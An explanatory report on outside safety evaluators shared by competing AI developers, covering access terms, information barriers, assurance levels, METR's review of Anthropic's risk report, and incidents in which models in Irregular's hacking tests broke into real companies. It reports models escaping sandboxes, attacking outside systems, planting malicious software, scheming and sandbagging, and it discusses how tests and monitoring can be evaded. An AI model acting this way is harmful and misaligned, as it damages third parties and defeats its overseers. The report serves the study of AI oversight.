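# Safety auditors and incident responders shared by competing AI developers

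## What a shared safety provider does and what its contracts must settle

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete to build the most capable AI systems and to attract customers, staff and investors, but all three use the same few outside organisations to test their models and check their safety practices. A shared provider is an organisation that supplies safety services to two or more competing AI developers. Apollo Research, for example, looks for scheming, in which an AI model appears to follow its developer's wishes while covertly pursuing another goal. Apollo's *18 Month Update* (2024) lists all three companies among its partners.

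OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Apollo's clients, each get specialists whom they would struggle to hire and who have already seen how a rival's models misbehave. They also get assessments that outsiders have more reason to believe than the companies' own. Their main fear is that their secrets will leak. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies worried in October 2026 that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals, and that published findings could reveal more. Apollo gets to study models that the public cannot reach, and having a second client makes it less dependent on the first. But a client that dislikes a report can refuse the next contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

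### Four kinds of service

Suppose a developer is training a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs over many steps without supervision. The developer keeps the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access, and claims the agent cannot get out.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Here the evaluator puts the agent in a copy of the sandbox, sets it tasks that would be easier with outside help, and counts how often it tries to leave and succeeds. An audit is an outside check of the developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Starting from the claim, the auditor reads the design documents, questions the engineers, repeats some of the developer's tests and checks that the sandbox she examined is the one in daily use. Monitoring is ongoing observation of a model in training or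 use to detect harmful behaviour. Software reads the agent's actions as they happen and raises an alarm if the agent starts probing the network. Incident response begins once the agent has escaped. The responders cut it off, notify the owners of any systems it reached and use the records to work out how it escaped.

These services overlap, since most audits include evaluations and a responder can do little without monitoring logs. But they require quite different things from a developer. An evaluator can do useful work with access to a model for a week or two. An auditor needs access to documents and staff, a monitoring provider needs a standing connection to live systems, and a responder needs a promise of access at short notice. An embedded evaluator, who works inside a developer for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff, may do several of these jobs at once.

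### The main providers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own and investigates how agents misbehave. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming. Transluce develops methods for examining model behaviour and reviews the tests that developers run themselves. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology, because of concern that they could help people make weapons. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking ability. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's staff analysing OpenAI's models during training. The consulting firm Accenture entered the field through its specialist AI business Faculty, which Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator.

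NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that METR, SecureBio and Transluce are non-profits. Accenture, Goodfire and Irregular are commercial companies. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR he estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

### Access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 developers and evaluators mostly worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that in some cases the public never learned the evaluator's name. Such a contract has to settle at least access, scope, payment and publication.

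Access comes first because everything else depends on it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide it into the model itself, information about the model, and time. For the model there are three grades:

- With black-box access the evaluator sends in questions and reads the answers, sometimes together with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.
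- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word.
- White-box access opens up all the internal activity, and allows the evaluator to fine-tune the model, which means training it further.

The grade of access matters most when a model fails a dangerous task. The model may lack the ability, be refusing, or be underperforming on purpose, and an evaluator who sees only its answers can hardly tell which. Seeing the chain of thought helps, and so does testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. Fine-tuning helps more, because it can reveal an ability that prompting did not. Developers have good reason to be cautious about granting this access, because an evaluator can analyse word probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and a helpful-only model would also help with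 a real cyberattack.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by how much model access and information the evaluator gets. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might be enough for a minor update. AL2, grey-box access with substantial information, would suit a release with a marked increase in ability. AL3, white-box access with comprehensive information, is for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They match these levels, by their own interpretation, to the wording of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it.

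Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio agreed on five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but, according to NPR, received four. It cut down its assessment to fit. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

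### Scope

The scope is the set of questions, models and dates that the contract lets the provider examine. It also determines what kind of check the developer is buying. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, distinguishes three kinds. In confirmation, the outsider re-runs the developer's tests or examines whether their results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider uses methods it chooses, which may include trying to break the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. Only confirmation and robustness assessments test the developer's safety claims, so a press release that mentions "outside experts" doesn't show that they tested those claims unless it also describes their role.

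An audit with a narrow scope can produce a finding that is true but misleading. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which the auditor examines one part and a reader assumes the result applies to the whole. A developer has many models at any moment, including internal research versions with wider permissions than the public product, and an audit of the flagship does not cover those. The developer may also change the configuration after the audit, by adding a tool or relaxing a filter, without changing the underlying model. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. In the sandbox example, an evaluator could correctly report that the released agent never escaped, even though an earlier version did so during training.

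That last possibility is central to the case for embedded work. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper. The point about timing still holds, because evaluators who test only the finished model cannot find a fault in a training run while it is under way.

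### Payment and publication

A contract names who pays, how much, and for what. Free computing time and early access to models also have value. METR says it accepts these but takes no other payment from AI companies. AEF-1 rules out fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues agree with that rule but think it is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract. They also want strict boundaries between audit work and other services, such as consulting, that the same firm sells to the same client.

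Publication terms determine what outsiders learn. Developers usually keep a right to remove specified kinds of information from a report before it is published. Reuters saw one contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Few people object to such terms in principle, but the details a company most wants to protect can be the ones readers need to judge the risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, the number of times the sandboxed agent escaped and the flaw it used are security-sensitive, but they are also the main finding.

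One partial remedy is to give the provider the right to describe its working conditions even when its findings stay secret. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces four months of work inside OpenAI, calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Readers can then at least give less weight to a reassuring report from a team that saw very little.

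### The information barrier

These four matters could be enough for a provider with only one client in the industry. Once it takes on a competitor of that client, it also needs an information barrier, which is a set of rules and technical controls that keep one client's secrets from staff who work for another.

A developer can control access to its files by keeping them on its own premises and machines, logging who opens them, and closing the accounts when the work ends. What people remember is much harder to control. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could inadvertently pass on tacit knowledge, or unwritten know-how. An evaluator who has watched one laboratory solve a training problem will still remember the solution when she reviews the next, and a non-disclosure agreement cannot stop that knowledge from shaping the questions she asks there.

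The stronger barriers restrict what individual staff may see or do. Brundage and colleagues borrow the "clean team" from company mergers, in which a few named individuals see the sensitive material and take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. In October 2026, Reuters reported that two further measures were under discussion. Laboratory employees would observe the evaluators at work, and nobody embedded at one laboratory could work at another at the same time. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Each measure has drawbacks. An observer may discourage employees from speaking frankly, and a provider with a dozen qualified people cannot easily keep half of them away from half of its clients.

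### Why developers share a provider

The shortage of experts would push developers towards the same providers even if nobody favoured sharing them. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. If every developer insisted on an exclusive auditor, most of those auditors would be inexperienced.

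Sharing also makes results easier to compare. Assessors design their tests differently and there are no agreed technical standards, so reports from two providers may not measure the same thing. A single provider can run the same test on every developer's models. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests for scheming that OpenAI developed with Apollo. In controlled settings, the tests revealed behaviour consistent with scheming across frontier models. Because they covered more than one company's models, the results showed that the problem did not come from one developer's peculiar methods. But OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations that a standard harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task, can understate what a model can do if it omits features the model relies on. A provider may therefore have to choose between making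 results comparable across models and measuring each model accurately.

Brundage and colleagues give the most weight to learning. An auditor with several clients can recognize a pattern in what any one company would see as a one-off accident, and can pass on safeguards that work. This is the strongest reason for sharing an auditor, but it conflicts with the information barrier. An auditor who tells one client how another fixed a weakness is passing on a safety lesson and also leaking the other client's information. A barrier strict enough to stop every leak would stop these lessons too, unless the contracts say in advance which kinds of safety finding the auditor may share.

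### Why sharing can go wrong

A provider's financial dependence on its clients may be a larger problem for the public than leaks, the fear that developers voice most. Brundage and colleagues see the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. Financial auditing typically treats a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's yearly fees. AI has too few leading developers for that rule to work as it stands. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, and a provider that served only those six, in equal parts, would take nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that the threshold may have to be higher, or that audit firms may need income from outside the leading developers.

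A provider with more clients has less to fear from any one of them, but its mistakes do more harm. A common-mode failure is one fault that harms several clients because they all depend on the same provider or system. It can be a technical defect, such as the fault in one of Irregular's test environments that affected several developers. It can also be a blind spot in a test. If every developer relies on one provider's test for scheming, and models learn to recognise that test, then every developer is falsely reassured at the same time, with no second opinion to contradict the result. Developers value a shared test because its results are comparable, but in this case the matching results make the error look like agreement.

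### Rivals as each other's testers

Developers can also test one another without a provider. In early summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house tests for misaligned behaviour on each other's public models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. The team tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to support misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and human oversight. The tests used simulated settings, with some of the safeguards around the models switched off. The team found OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as Anthropic's own models.

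Having rival laboratories test each other's models avoids the shortage of experts, since the laboratories employ so many of them, and neither side has to flatter the other to win its next contract. Because the tester may gain commercially if its rival looks bad, a favourable finding is fairly credible and an unfavourable one is harder to interpret. The method cannot go very deep, however. The exercise covered models that were already public, and it is difficult to imagine either company giving its closest competitor access to an unfinished training run. A third party with an information barrier, even an imperfect one, seems more likely to get that access.

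### The AI Assurance Levels

An audit may rest on three weeks of questions to a model or on a year of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. These are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator may access. High assurance does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

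| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through a black-box connection, chain of thought, safety filters on and off, a few internal documents, written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
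| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, full safety documentation, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; policies not followed in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware |
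| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of AAL-3, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

For the sandboxed agent, an AAL-1 auditor could say that the agent did not get out in three weeks of tests. At AAL-2 she could add that she repeated the developer's escape tests with the same result, and that the sandbox she studied matches the one in use. An AAL-3 auditor would watch the training runs and could say that no major run took place outside the sandbox. An AAL-4 auditor could say the same, with enough evidence to convince someone who assumes the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues have agreements between the United States and China in mind for that level, which they model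 on arms-control inspection.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it estimated that AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. With large investments soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The paper describes the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the upper levels are closer to hopes than forecasts, since the methods for AAL-4 do not yet exist. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors, so some of the people proposing more auditing would be the ones carrying it out.

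The scheme's rules on independence tighten with each level. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosing conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, the auditor must spread its revenue across clients and observe cooling-off periods when staff move to or from a developer. AAL-3 requires that someone other than the audited company pay. AAL-4 requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies, so one shared provider could not deliver it alone. The field would need several complete teams, and there are already too few people who can do this work.

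## METR: one assessor with the secrets of four rivals

In February and March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single project, with access to the most capable models each company was using internally. METR was studying loss of control, in which AI agents act against their developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop them. METR had not always had such access. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its work with developers as informal pilots and said it had no formal access commitments from them. By late 2025, METR was aiming to assess the risk across the whole industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

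### Four private reports and a public one

Under agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy helped METR negotiate, each company let METR test its models and gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, whether they pursued the goals their developers intended, and how the company kept them under control (Neal & Leroy, 2026). METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages on all four.

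The private reports let METR tell Meta, for example, exactly where its safeguards were weak without telling Google. For the public report, METR needed a company's approval to disclose that company's non-public evidence. According to METR's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no other editorial control. A company could therefore keep a fact from the public but had no right to change a conclusion METR drew from it, so readers have to take such conclusions partly on trust.

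METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), broad analysis and deep access let it make a statement with fewer caveats than its earlier projects had needed. Working with several developers helped, since an assessor who had seen only one could hardly have generalised about the rest. But the evidence comes only from the four companies that agreed to take part.

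### Assessing a company instead of a release

A test at release is meant to check whether the public can safely use a nearly finished model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which mainly endanger the customer. But an AI model may spend months writing code inside the company before any customer sees it, and some models never go on sale.

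A periodic assessment happens on a schedule and covers the whole company. The assessor asks which models exist, what staff let them do, what systems they can reach, and whether anyone would notice and stop an agent that misbehaved. Much of this depends on the company rather than the model. The same agent could be fairly safe at a company that watches it closely and dangerous at one that does not, but a test of the agent alone would give the same result for both. METR considers periodic assessment much more promising for risks of this kind than the usual practice of examining a single model before its public release.

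The arrangement also suits a shared assessor. METR could examine all four competitors over the same two months, even though they rarely launch models in the same week. Since the assessment isn't tied to a launch, the assessor should feel less pressure to finish quickly.

The main weakness is that the results go out of date. When METR published in May, it said the agents' ability to sustain an unauthorised operation would probably grow substantially within months. A model that a company finished in April would have to wait for the next round. METR has therefore kept testing individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

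### How the information barrier works

Each of the four companies had to trust METR to keep its secrets from the other three. In February 2026, METR published an outline of how it protects confidential information. The measures are mainly meant to prevent leaks in conversation and through computer systems, though limiting who knows what also limits the harm a dishonest employee could do.

**Confidentiality levels.** METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR itself. The levels cover information about models, relationships with developers, policy work and funding. The names of documents and chat channels start with the level, so staff don't have to remember it, and nobody can share a document outside METR without explicitly marking it for sharing. This prevents people from forwarding a file without realising that it is sensitive, but it does not help when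 someone assigns information the wrong level. In 2026 METR discovered sensitive model data in a database meant to hold only ordinary results.

When a developer gives METR a non-public model, METR invents an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". Someone who overhears them or glances at a screen learns little. But if METR is busy with playful-panda in the weeks before a well-known company launches a model, a colleague could probably guess whose model it is.

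METR publishes the agent software that it uses to run models through tasks, and its core team can see the code that analyses the results. A change made for one developer's model could reveal the model's name or an unusual feature to everyone who uses the shared code, so for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy of both that only the people on that evaluation can open. If someone then finds a better way to run the tests, other teams will want it, and somebody has to decide whether sharing the improvement would reveal anything about the model that prompted it.

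METR's evaluation platform allows only the researchers assigned to a model to question it and read its answers. A colleague working on a rival developer's model cannot read those transcripts, and an intruder who took over that colleague's account should not be able to either. The restriction cannot cover what the assigned researchers remember.

METR's staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. They may say that a company's safety policy lacks some element, or that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests. They should not say that "no lab" has anything close to a certain ability, because a listener who knows that they test unreleased models could take this as inside information. Saying which models METR does not have can also be revealing, because it narrows down the ones it does. METR also warns staff about thin walls, calendar entries that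 appear on meeting-room screens, and bets on public prediction markets. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. These measures make careless disclosure less likely, but someone who intends to tell a friend at a rival company can still do so in private.

METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses, reviews them afterwards, and praises staff who handle secrets carefully. The log can stop the same mistake from happening twice, but it doesn't help with the first leak or with leaks that nobody notices or admits to.

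The largest remaining gap is that researchers remember what they have seen. METR's outline does not mention a waiting period between work on one developer's model and work on a rival's, though the outline is only a summary and METR may have unpublished rules. A long waiting period would be hard to manage because METR lists only about 25 technical staff on its website. Divided equally among four companies, they would form teams of about six, and each team would need its own specialists in monitoring, alignment and measuring models' abilities. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers.

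The joint report creates a further problem because at least a few people at METR must have known its findings from all four companies in order to write about the industry as a whole. An information barrier can keep that group small but cannot eliminate it.

### The review of Anthropic's risk report

METR showed how far it was willing to criticise a client when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and all of the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

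Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it is the field its staff know best. The company argued that if Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it was not close to automating research in any dangerous field, and the risk was low. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

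METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies problems throughout this argument, most of them with the survey. The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent, but a claim of very low risk depends on distinguishing the two.

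Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that people may feel pressed to give a reassuring answer in a conversation. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed the employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey's title and wording could steer employees towards low estimates. METR's earlier experiments with programmers had already made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their own work.

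METR's other objections did not depend on flaws in the survey. Anthropic had not argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before research in other dangerous fields. It had also set its threshold at full automation. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously.

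METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own measurements of Claude models and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. Even if Opus 4.6 was safe, an unreliable survey could produce the same reassuring result for a later model that was not. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1 per cent.

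### Why there are two versions

METR's official review began on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one of the version METR expected after Anthropic's corrections. METR published both in May.

The updated version drops two objections. METR had learned that one of the five employees never directly answered the central question after Anthropic followed up, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR rated this a significant issue. The other objection, a minor one, was that the survey asked about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software but Anthropic's report left out that word, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points. METR's main finding, that the evidence did not adequately support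 the conclusion, is the same in both versions.

Readers who had only the updated review would have seen a corrected report and no complaint from METR about how Anthropic had presented its evidence. They would not have known that the first published account of the survey was wrong, or that it took an outsider to get it corrected. The original review alone would have left them reading METR's criticism of sentences that Anthropic was about to change. METR advises readers to use the original because it assesses the report as METR received it.

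In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) explains that both the report and the review went through several revisions as the two organisations exchanged drafts and evidence. That process can produce a better report, but it makes the assessor's influence hard to see. By March 2026, METR (2026) had improved on this practice by publishing separate reviews of two versions of another Anthropic report.

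The terms of the May review gave METR less independence than its contents suggest. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication altogether. METR accepted the veto because the process was still a pilot, and it wants future agreements to allow redactions only. Anthropic used neither power. METR had also secured the right to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto harder to use, since outsiders who knew about the review would have noticed if it never appeared.

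After this criticism, METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, publishing the reviews in October and November 2026. METR takes no payment from developers, so an offended developer's main recourse is to withdraw access, which Anthropic did not do. But METR had endorsed Anthropic's conclusion and criticised only how Anthropic reached it. A review that found a model too dangerous to release would be a harder test of METR's independence, because the developer's revenue would be at stake.

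### What readers lose without comparisons

METR compares models by name when it publishes test results. It says less about how well each company supervises its models, which outsiders are much less able to find out for themselves. METR's summary of the four-company assessment describes the companies' monitoring as "of variable quality" without saying whose was good and whose was poor.

A business choosing a supplier, an engineer choosing an employer, and a regulator with time to inspect only one of the four companies would all like to know how each one did. When the verdict covers only the group, they can't credit the most careful company or blame the least careful. Each company can still use its private report to fix its own weaknesses, but it faces little outside pressure to spend the money.

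There is still a good case for METR's restraint. Participation was voluntary, and a company that expected to come last in a ranking could have refused to join or shared less. Even findings without names can expose companies when there are only four participants. If METR wrote that just one of the four had a certain safeguard, that company would know that its three rivals lacked it. A reasonable compromise might be to name which companies pass or fail a published minimum standard, without publishing a full ranking. That would require a standard the companies accept, and none exists yet for most of these practices.

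Redactions can prevent comparison between developers even when an assessor is willing to publish detailed results about one of them. In November 2026 METR reported on how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. It estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the redacted material included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. If another developer allowed a similar study, outsiders could compare the two headline figures but would struggle to explain any difference.

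### One target for attackers

METR is a small non-profit that works with four competing AI companies, so a thief could obtain secrets from all four by attacking it alone. Its records include answers from unreleased models, keys for using those models, and in some cases information about a company's designs, training methods and release dates. METR does not list copies of the models themselves among the data it holds, so a thief probably could not steal one from it. But a stolen key could let the thief use an unreleased model, possibly without its normal safeguards.

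Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven risks of giving outsiders access to AI models: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that persists after it should have ended. The study draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and the British defence institute RUSI published it with support from Google. Its remedies start from familiar security principles, such as giving each person only the access their work requires, ending that access on a fixed date, and planning for an attacker to eventually get in.

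METR has had trouble with two of the seven. METR (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker had stolen a key for using public models that March. A researcher who had no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the software had silently switched off the login page. Over three weeks the attacker used up about $600,000 in credits. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests use so much computing, and partly because the developer had donated the credits, so there was no bill to alert anyone. The key also had no spending limit.

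The second case came closer to exposing the developers' secrets. In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to advanced models. METR saw them probe its public systems and try to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public website accidentally let outsiders query unpublished results in the database that wrongly contained sensitive model data. METR shut down nearly all its public services after the warning, then restored the faulty one a few days later without noticing the flaw. An independent researcher eventually found it and reported it to METR for a reward.

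METR believes that the hackers never discovered the flaw and that nobody took sensitive information in either case. Its outside security consultants confirmed its findings about the March theft. METR has since moved its public websites onto separate systems, hired a security lead and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It already held a SOC 2 Type I certificate, a common security credential that covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date but not how well they work over time. In both cases, staff had created the weak point by setting something up outside the intended controls or filling it with the wrong data.

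Developers can reduce the danger by letting the assessor hold less of their confidential material. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has tried an audit in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an auditor can analyse confidential material without taking it away. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites AVERI's Carly Tryens, who presents the enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. If METR worked with all four companies in this way, someone who broke into its systems would find much less. But METR would then need a way to check that no company had left relevant records out of the enclave.

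## Irregular: one faulty test environment, several developers

All four companies in METR's joint assessment are clients of Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking ability. During Irregular's tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into real organisations' computer systems. The test machines should have had no internet connection, but some did.

### The tests and the break-ins

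The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which human security specialists also use for practice. The tester hides a piece of information, the flag, in an imitation company network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. To measure the model's full ability, developers often supply it without the filters that stop the public version from helping hackers. The test network's isolation is then the main protection for people outside it.

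The test environment had two faults: some machines could reach the internet, and Irregular had given a fictional target company a name that matched a real web address. A model that failed to reach the fictional company inside the test could go online and find a real one with the same name.

The first known break-in happened in January 2026. According to an assessment Anthropic published in September, an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 got into outside systems after finding that it could not abort its task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three more incidents, the earliest from April. In the most damaging one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company that shared the fictional target's name. It did this in four runs, took login credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos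 5 put harmful software on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In May, Google's Gemini got into protected systems at three companies, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google says Gemini caused no damage. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a website whose name matched the fictional target's, and that Irregular has found no effect beyond that site's data. Meta has confirmed that one of its models breached an outside organisation. The New York Times' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* says details of that case are scarce.

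Adding these accounts together would not give a reliable count of victims. Irregular's August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, states that models from a few of the company's clients attacked the same website, so one victim may appear in several disclosures.

### What each side believed about the internet

Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, and Anthropic thought this was true. Its July report first attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, then to a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that an error in setting up the isolation controls had led to a misunderstanding. He also blamed time pressure.

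The two explanations call for different precautions. If Irregular knew that some tests had internet access and its clients did not, a short written description of the setup would have revealed the disagreement. If Irregular also thought the network was closed, both sides would have approved a false description, and someone would have had to try reaching the internet from inside the test to discover the mistake.

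Irregular's post-mortem doesn't make clear which it was. The company writes that it provided internet access unintentionally, but also that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. Lahav had released few technical details by November, according to Bloomberg.

Anthropic acknowledges that testing every network path beforehand and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. The developers could have made either check themselves. Anthropic also says that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. Each developer seems to have relied on Irregular to isolate the network, so there was no second safeguard when Irregular made a mistake.

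### From discovery to disclosure

Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face. In that separate incident, the models used a previously unknown flaw to get past a barrier. Press accounts sometimes confuse the two. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), for instance, mentions AI agents coordinating their attacks, a detail from the Hugging Face case. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction because Anthropic's models had used a connection that was already open and had not "escaped".

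Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which involved six runs and three outside organisations. It informed Irregular and began contacting the organisations on 27 July. Irregular informed OpenAI two days later.

| Developer | When the runs took place | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
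| Anthropic | January 2026, and from April | Its own review, 23–24 July; the January case in August | 30 July; the January case in September |
| OpenAI | Not stated | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | From Irregular, late July | First week of August |
| Google | May 2026 | In July; accounts differ on how | 18 September |

Reports conflict on how Google learned of the incidents. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* says that Google detected them itself in July, while Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* says that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month. Both may be right, since a warning from Irregular could have prompted Google to check its own logs. Google confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. According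 to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google maintained that it did not need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended.

That reasoning covers Gemini's behaviour but leaves out the fault in Irregular's shared test environment. Such a fault concerns everyone who uses the environment or relies on its results, however well one client's model behaved. The public did not learn that a fourth developer was involved until seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

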